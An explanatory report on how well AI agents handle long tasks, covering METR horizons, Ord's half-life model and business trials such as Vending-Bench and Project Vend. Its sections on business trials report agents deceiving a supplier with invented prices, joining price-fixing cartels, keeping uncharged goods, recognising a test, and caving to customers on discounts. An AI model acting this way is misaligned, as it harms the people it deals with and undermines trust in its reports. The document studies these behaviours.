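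With only 92 pairs, chance alone could move the model's score by about ten points either way, so Fable 5 may have been little better than random guessing or not far behind people. The right answers were also researchers' opinions, and because people often disagree about research proposals, Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs on which researchers felt strongly. A model might disagree with those researchers and still have good judgement, although it would be odd for that to happen mostly on the pairs where experts are surest.

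The kind of feedback available seems to explain more of the unevenness in these results than the domain does. Models improved quickly at both contest maths and programming, which are different subjects, because computers can check the answers. Within AI research, models are far better at writing software than at deciding which test of an AI system is worth building. These results make it harder to argue that models plan equally well everywhere, or that the limits of their skill match the boundaries between professions.

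The gap may close, but Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. Slow feedback makes the models harder to measure as well as to train.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, looks at research tasks that the company's staff delegated to agents. It estimates that agents finished, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

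Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex inference coding. Inference means running a model after it has been trained, and the software for it has to be fast as well as correct. Both jobs are part of AI research at one company, so an agent's success rate can vary by about a factor of three within what most people would call a single domain.

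The rise from 23% to 46% is hard to interpret because the staff choose what to delegate. The figures understate the improvement if staff hand over harder work as agents improve, but overstate it if staff have learned which tasks suit agents and delegate more of those.

In September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition requires only some of these longer tasks, a system could meet it and still fail at more than half of the tasks that take an afternoon. People at OpenAI still chose the research priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue, so they supplied much of the judgement that METR found models lacked.

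Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks such figures discredit the best-known forecasts of AI progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmarks with horizons for real work at OpenAI and Google. For the same models at 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, Naam's method gave a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply in-house horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

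Naam acknowledges three objections, one of which is that the benchmark horizons may come from the wrong measure. Naam converted them from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, rather than using METR's own measurements. An estimate of 26.7 hours is also well beyond the 16 hours at which METR had stopped trusting its own tasks.

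Another objection is that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of the others. Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, so outsiders can't check. Such a lead could explain part of the gap for the best models of September, but not much of the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, which compare each model with itself.

The last objection is that some in-house tasks may be impossible, for example because the necessary data doesn't exist. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a curve like METR's, that alone makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter. If 20% are impossible, the 80% horizon is zero, however good the agent is.

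OpenAI's other figure, that agents finish 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, suggests that something like this is happening. It implies a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, about ten times the 80% horizon of 12 minutes. On METR's tasks, the ratio is only about five. So a surprising number of the in-house failures are on short tasks, where length can't be the reason. On these rough numbers, Naam would have found a gap about half as large at 50% success.

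The two kinds of horizon may also be based on how long different people take. METR's contractors are new to the project and take longer than someone who works on it every day. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, a two-hour task by METR's measure might be a 30-minute task by OpenAI's.

Naam's gap between tidy and untidy versions of similar work would still be large even if these corrections reduced it to a factor of five. METR had found the same thing on a smaller scale. Agents did worse on its messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole than when it was checked automatically. Long horizons on tidy tasks are therefore a poor guide to how an agent would do in a messy setting, even within the same subject.

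### Is length a skill of its own?

An agent might finish longer tasks because it makes fewer mistakes at each step, not because it plans better. If it gets 99% of steps right and any mistake makes the task fail, it has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of finishing a 693-step task, though only its accuracy at each step has improved.

The philosopher Toby Ord turned this idea into a model in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Ord assumes that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. If *t* is the length of the task and *T*₅₀ is the agent's 50% horizon, then:

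$$\text{chance of success} = 0.5^{\,t/T_{50}}$$

This is the formula for radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Raising 0.5 to the power of 0.32 gives about 0.8, so the 80% horizon should be about 32% of the 50% horizon.

METR's 2025 paper found that the length of task an AI model completes 80% of the time (its 80% horizon) is roughly a fifth of the length it completes half the time (its 50% horizon). GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Ord's model would have predicted an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. For OpenAI's earlier model o3, the horizons were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.22.

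The table compares Ord's model with METR's logistic curve at the average steepness that METR reported for its own tasks.

| Length of task | Success in Ord's model | Success on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 88% |
| A fifth of it | 87% | 80% |
| Equal to it | 50% | 50% |
| Twice as long | 25% | 35% |
| Five times as long | 3% | 20% |
| Ten times as long | 0.1% | 12% |

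On METR's curve, agents fail more often at short tasks than Ord's model predicts and succeed much more often at very long ones. This could be because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, rather than because agents have a special ability to handle length. GPT-5, for example, always succeeded at a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed at another third.

A mix of easy and hard tasks is enough to produce the lower ratio. Suppose an agent follows Ord's formula exactly but has a horizon of 30 minutes on half of its tasks and 8 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate would fall to 80% at about 20 minutes and to 50% at about 90 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. So the measured ratios are compatible with Ord's idea if an agent's reliability varies between kinds of task.

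If Ord is right, a long horizon is weak evidence of general intelligence. A planner limited to one domain could have a very long horizon just by being extremely reliable at the steps that domain requires. It would also have no separate planning skill to carry over, so its horizon in a new domain would depend on how well it did each step there.

But a formula for steps doesn't explain why a step succeeds. In METR's debugging example, the twentieth repair is difficult partly because the agent must remember the previous nineteen. An agent with a poor memory would look unreliable at late steps, and a better memory would make it more reliable at each step. We could also describe this improvement as better planning.

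Ord's model also treats every mistake as final, whereas a planner is supposed to notice mistakes and change the plan. Ord observed that people's success in METR's data declines more slowly with task length than his model predicts, and suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier errors. That skill matters more in longer tasks because there are more mistakes to recover from. The patient Elliot did each step of his work well but didn't finish it, which is another reason to doubt that reliable steps are always enough.

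### One factor behind many scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a "general factor", a single number for each person that helps predict their score on every test. If AI models' scores had a strong general factor that included long tasks, it would suggest that planning improves along with other skills.

In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac looked for a general factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. They found strong evidence of one, as models that did well on one test generally did well on the others. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues had found that three factors best explained the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and a more basic skill at modelling language. Neither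 group studied long projects.

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on the same tendency, since a single scale for many benchmarks is useful only if models' scores mostly rise and fall together. But in 2025 Epoch's Greg Burnham analysed the group's benchmark data and found a second pattern besides general capability. Some models were relatively good at acting as agents and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. He called this "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models showed it most clearly. This hints that skill at acting over many steps is partly separate from a model's other abilities, at least when one company puts more effort into it than others do.

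A strong general factor wouldn't prove that the abilities depend on one another. Newer cars have better brakes and better radios, so the two go together across fifty years of cars, although brakes do nothing for a radio. Newer AI models have more computing power and more training data of every kind, which could improve separate abilities at the same time. Comparing models of the same age and size would remove some of this effect, but there are far fewer of those to compare.

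A general factor also wouldn't show that each model is equally good at every kind of task. Consider three models with horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours at programming and 1, 2 and 4 minutes at using a computer. In both domains the horizon doubles from one model to the next, so one factor completely explains the differences between the models. Yet each model's horizon is sixty times shorter for using a computer than for programming.

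The result also depends on the choice of systems. These studies tested only language models, which companies train on text about nearly everything. They didn't include MuZero's Go network or a Waymo car, each of which plans well in one domain but would score zero on a reading test. The general factor describes how general-purpose models differ from one another, so it can't show that a system must be general-purpose to plan well.

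A training experiment would be more informative. A company could give one of two copies of a model extra practice at month-long software projects, then test both on legal work. If the practised copy did better than the other on long cases but no better on short legal questions, it would have learned something about handling long tasks that carries over between domains. If it improved equally at both, it would have learned something broader than planning.

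## How AI agents perform when they run a business or project over weeks

Most of METR's tasks have a clear end, such as a repaired program. The trials most like the imaginary cheese shop instead give an agent one broad aim, usually to make money, and leave it to work out the steps over weeks or months of real or simulated time.

*My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023) proposed giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The AI would have to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns, though people could still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign documents. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, wanted to measure what a machine can achieve, not whether it is intelligent. He called a system that could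 pass "artificial capable intelligence", a stage between the AI of 2023 and AGI, and thought it might be only two years away. *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026) reported that in January 2026 he still described it as the next big milestone and specified that the AI must make the money legally.

A single attempt at this test would prove little either way. Most competent people who tried to multiply their money by ten in a few months would fail, and a reckless gambler might succeed. Repeated success in different markets would be much better evidence.

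### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, began with a simulated vending machine. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a language model started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. The agent looked up products online and emailed wholesalers, and another language model wrote their replies. A formula calculated sales from the price, the weather, the day of the week and the choice of products. A second agent filled the machine and collected the cash. Each run lasted up to 2,000 messages, which could cover several months of simulated time.

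Each model had five runs, and its score was the value of its cash and unsold stock at the end. For comparison, one person with no practice did the same task for five hours.

| Who ran the machine | Average final value | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The person got through only 67 simulated days, about half Sonnet's average, but Sonnet also earned more per day, roughly $14 compared with $5. However, Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run.

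Many of the failures began when an agent read a delivery date in a supplier's email, assumed the goods had arrived by that morning, and tried to restock the machine before they had. A person would probably have checked again that evening. In its shortest run, Sonnet instead decided the business had collapsed and announced that it was closing. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened legal action, first giving 30 days' notice and eventually one second. In its worst run, o3-mini began writing out the names of its tools instead of using them, and did so for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended.

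The first mistake here was harmless, and the agent's reaction to it caused the damage, whereas Toby Ord's model of long tasks treats every mistake as fatal. Memory doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The agents could see only their most recent messages, plus any notes they chose to look up, but Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled up. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini more memory, it did worse.

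### A full year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and is messier. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, others go out of business, deliveries run late, and customers demand refunds. The agent gets better tools for taking notes and setting reminders. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

The table shows average balances from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September, and two from 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item published in November. All balances except the last are rounded to the nearest $100.

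| Model | Balance after a year, starting with $500 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |

Gemini multiplied its money by 33, more than three times the multiple Suleyman's test requires. But a high multiple is much easier to reach with $500 than with $100,000. One vending machine can sell only a limited number of drinks, so an agent starting with $100,000 would have to find a different business.

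The best models no longer break down partway through a run. Andon Labs found that they use their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. Fable 5.2, however, placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices and paid 40% more than it needed to for the same goods, according to 新智元. It also recognised the test, recalled from the published paper how the simulation calculates sales, and suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps. Andon Labs thought that its reluctance to take risks only partly explained its low score.

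### Real shops

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which they named Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in an experiment called Project Vend. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers for several weeks, while people did the physical work. Anthropic reported that the shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

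In the second phase, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also rewrote Claudius's instructions and gave it better tools, including a stock system that showed what each item had cost. Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer. Another agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive and set targets. The shop mostly stopped losing money and opened branches in New York and London.

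An agent with a chief executive did much worse at a newspaper's office. Futurism reported that it started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money. Andon Labs also operated real vending machines for other customers, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, although staff regularly stepped in to help. The agents handled small tasks well but planned poorly over the long term and often put pleasing customers ahead of profit.

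Andon Labs took on larger businesses in 2026. An agent called Luna manages a shop with human employees and a three-year lease, and another, Mona, manages a café in Sweden. Mona had made 44,000 kronor in sales and closed several business deals, according to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*. It also held an event at a loss for publicity, which may have been a sensible investment or an excuse for a bad deal. The sales figures don't show whether the café covers its rent and wages, and it's too early to know whether signing the shop's three-year lease was wise. Still, these businesses share most of the cheese shop's difficulties, including food that spoils.

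### Freelance jobs and research

Agents have also attempted complete projects for which clients had paid freelancers, in a test introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025). The test contains 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours, or about 25 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. An agent succeeds on a project if human judges find its work at least as good as the professional's.

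When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on about 39, or 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best success rate rose more than sixfold in under a year, but the best agent still failed on about five in six projects.

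These projects take many hours of work, but the agent gets a complete description at the start, and no client changes the requirements partway through. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that even high scores on such well-defined, self-contained tasks wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole profession's work.

Agents do worse on less tidy work. R&D World describes a trial in which agents had six days and $3,000 to carry out research. They reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments. Reviewers recommended rejecting the papers. METR similarly found that models are better at doing the steps of research than at judging which research is worth doing. In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested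 six models on tasks that Epoch AI staff do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of general capability.

### People, institutions, the self and physical things

According to the argument from breadth, a real-world planner needs models of people, institutions, itself and the physical world. Agents in the trials made mistakes in all four areas, though some mistakes belong to more than one.

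The early agents misjudged people mainly by giving in to them. Claudius offered Anthropic's employees a 25% discount even though nearly all its customers worked there. When a customer pointed this out, it announced an end to the discount, then brought it back within days. One of Andon Labs' real vending agents started a "happy hour" that let customers buy credit at a reduced price. Andon Labs called this effectively a loan on terrible terms, because the agent got a little cash now and owed a lot of stock later.

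Claudius remained too generous after it got an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Anthropic found that refunds and store credit rose, and that Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Seymour probably had the same weakness as Claudius because both ran on the same kind of model.

By 2026 some models had gone to the opposite extreme. To get lower prices from a new supplier, Claude Opus 5.5 took the prices it had actually paid, reduced them by about 21%, and told the supplier that its previous distributor had charged those amounts. Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 also refused refunds and that Grok 4.7 refused most of them. Bluffing successfully takes some understanding of the other side. But the suppliers in these runs are language models, and Andon Labs doesn't list reputation among the influences on sales,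 so an agent that treats customers badly may lose less than a real shop would.

Agents have also made basic mistakes about institutions. In the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius for a while told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. The Sonnet agent that contacted the FBI assumed it could end its duty to pay a daily fee by announcing that its business had closed. In phase two, an employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Seymour both supported the deal until someone told them that the United States has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. Many human shopkeepers wouldn't know about the ban either, but a careful one might ask a lawyer before signing an unusual contract.

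More recent models can handle routine orders and payments for a simulated year, but some break rules to make money. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for. In a version of Vending-Bench where several agents run machines at the same location, Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing cartels in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times in the same kind of contest and rejected it every time, so it evidently recognized what a cartel was. Opus 5 may have recognized this too, but the scores don't show whether an agent breaks a rule out of ignorance or indifference. A real business could end up in court in either case.

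In its best-known mistake, Claudius told customers on the morning of 1 April 2025 that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When they replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry things, it sent alarmed messages to Anthropic's security staff. It then noticed the date and wrongly concluded that someone had altered it as an April Fool's joke. An agent that misjudges its own abilities will make promises it can't keep, and later steps in a longer plan may depend on those promises.

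Fable 5.2 understood its situation more accurately, since it really was in a test, but this seems to have made it worse at running the shop. Even if an agent treats a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap, the machine still needs more drinks. An agent can therefore have a good model of itself and still use it badly.

The business trials provide little evidence about physical skill, because people or simulated helpers do the physical work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, tests this skill separately by having language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks.

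A model's performance at such work depends heavily on what it has to control. In Anthropic's robot experiments, language models mostly failed when they had to move the joints themselves, but they could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller, a separate program already trained to move the robot. The model could then decide where to go and what to pick up without working out how to stay upright.

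### What caused the improvement?

If agents have become better at running businesses because the underlying models have become more capable in general, this supports the view that long-horizon planning needs general intelligence. If they have improved because of tools and procedures designed for one kind of business, it is more plausible that an agent could plan well only in that business.

Vending-Bench 2 provides the best evidence of how much the models themselves contribute, because they all face the same task with the same tools. The highest score has risen by about $822 a month, according to Andon Labs. Procedures written for particular shops can't explain that increase. The models' developers had also been training them for many other kinds of work, such as programming.

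But a model that runs the vending machine better isn't always better in general. GPT-6 Astra was five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's ranking of overall ability, according to R&D World, yet it made nearly three times as much money. Opus 5.5 made less than the older Opus 5. Claude Opus 4.8 also did worse than Opus 4.7, partly because it coped less well with agents that tried to exploit it, according to a post collected by Backlist. General ability may still be necessary, since every model in the table has a good deal of it, but above that level other things seem to matter more, perhaps including skill at bargaining and willingness to take risks or lie.

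Companies may also have trained their models on simulated businesses. That would raise scores without any change to the tools, and outsiders couldn't distinguish the gain from an increase in general ability. Fable 5.2 had at least read about the test, although this doesn't seem to have helped it. *AutoVend* (2026), which tests agents on running vending machines at several sites, notes that it is hard to tell from final results alone why an agent succeeded. A balance of $15,000 might come from good demand forecasts, patient bargaining or a lucky choice of supplier.

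Project Vend doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new model and how much from the new tools and instructions, because Anthropic changed them all together. Anthropic thought the most useful change was making Claudius follow procedures, especially the rule about checking prices and delivery times before replying. This suggests much of the improvement came from outside the model. To find out how much, Anthropic would have needed to run one shop with the old model and the new procedures, and another with the new model and the old procedures.

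The Remote Labor Index has a similar problem, because the three newer models also had better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and keep working, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Among those three, Fable 5 succeeded about twice as often as Opus 4.8, which suggests that the choice of model mattered. But even if the scaffolding had caused all of the improvement since 2025, that wouldn't be strong evidence that planning is domain-bound, because the index covers work as different as architecture and audio editing, and software that helps with both isn't confined to one domain.

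The same is true of some of the tools in the shops. Notes and reminders would help with almost any long project, but a rule about checking wholesale prices helps mainly with buying and selling. Even that rule was useful only because Claudius could already read a supplier's web page and understand what a customer wanted. All these trials used general language models, so none tested whether a system trained only on shopkeeping could run a shop.

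The robot experiments come closest to separating the contributions of the general model and the specialised software, because Anthropic compared different ways of connecting language models to a robot. Newer models did better, but none could control a humanoid without a specialised controller. The humanoid needed both the model and the controller, which did different parts of the job.
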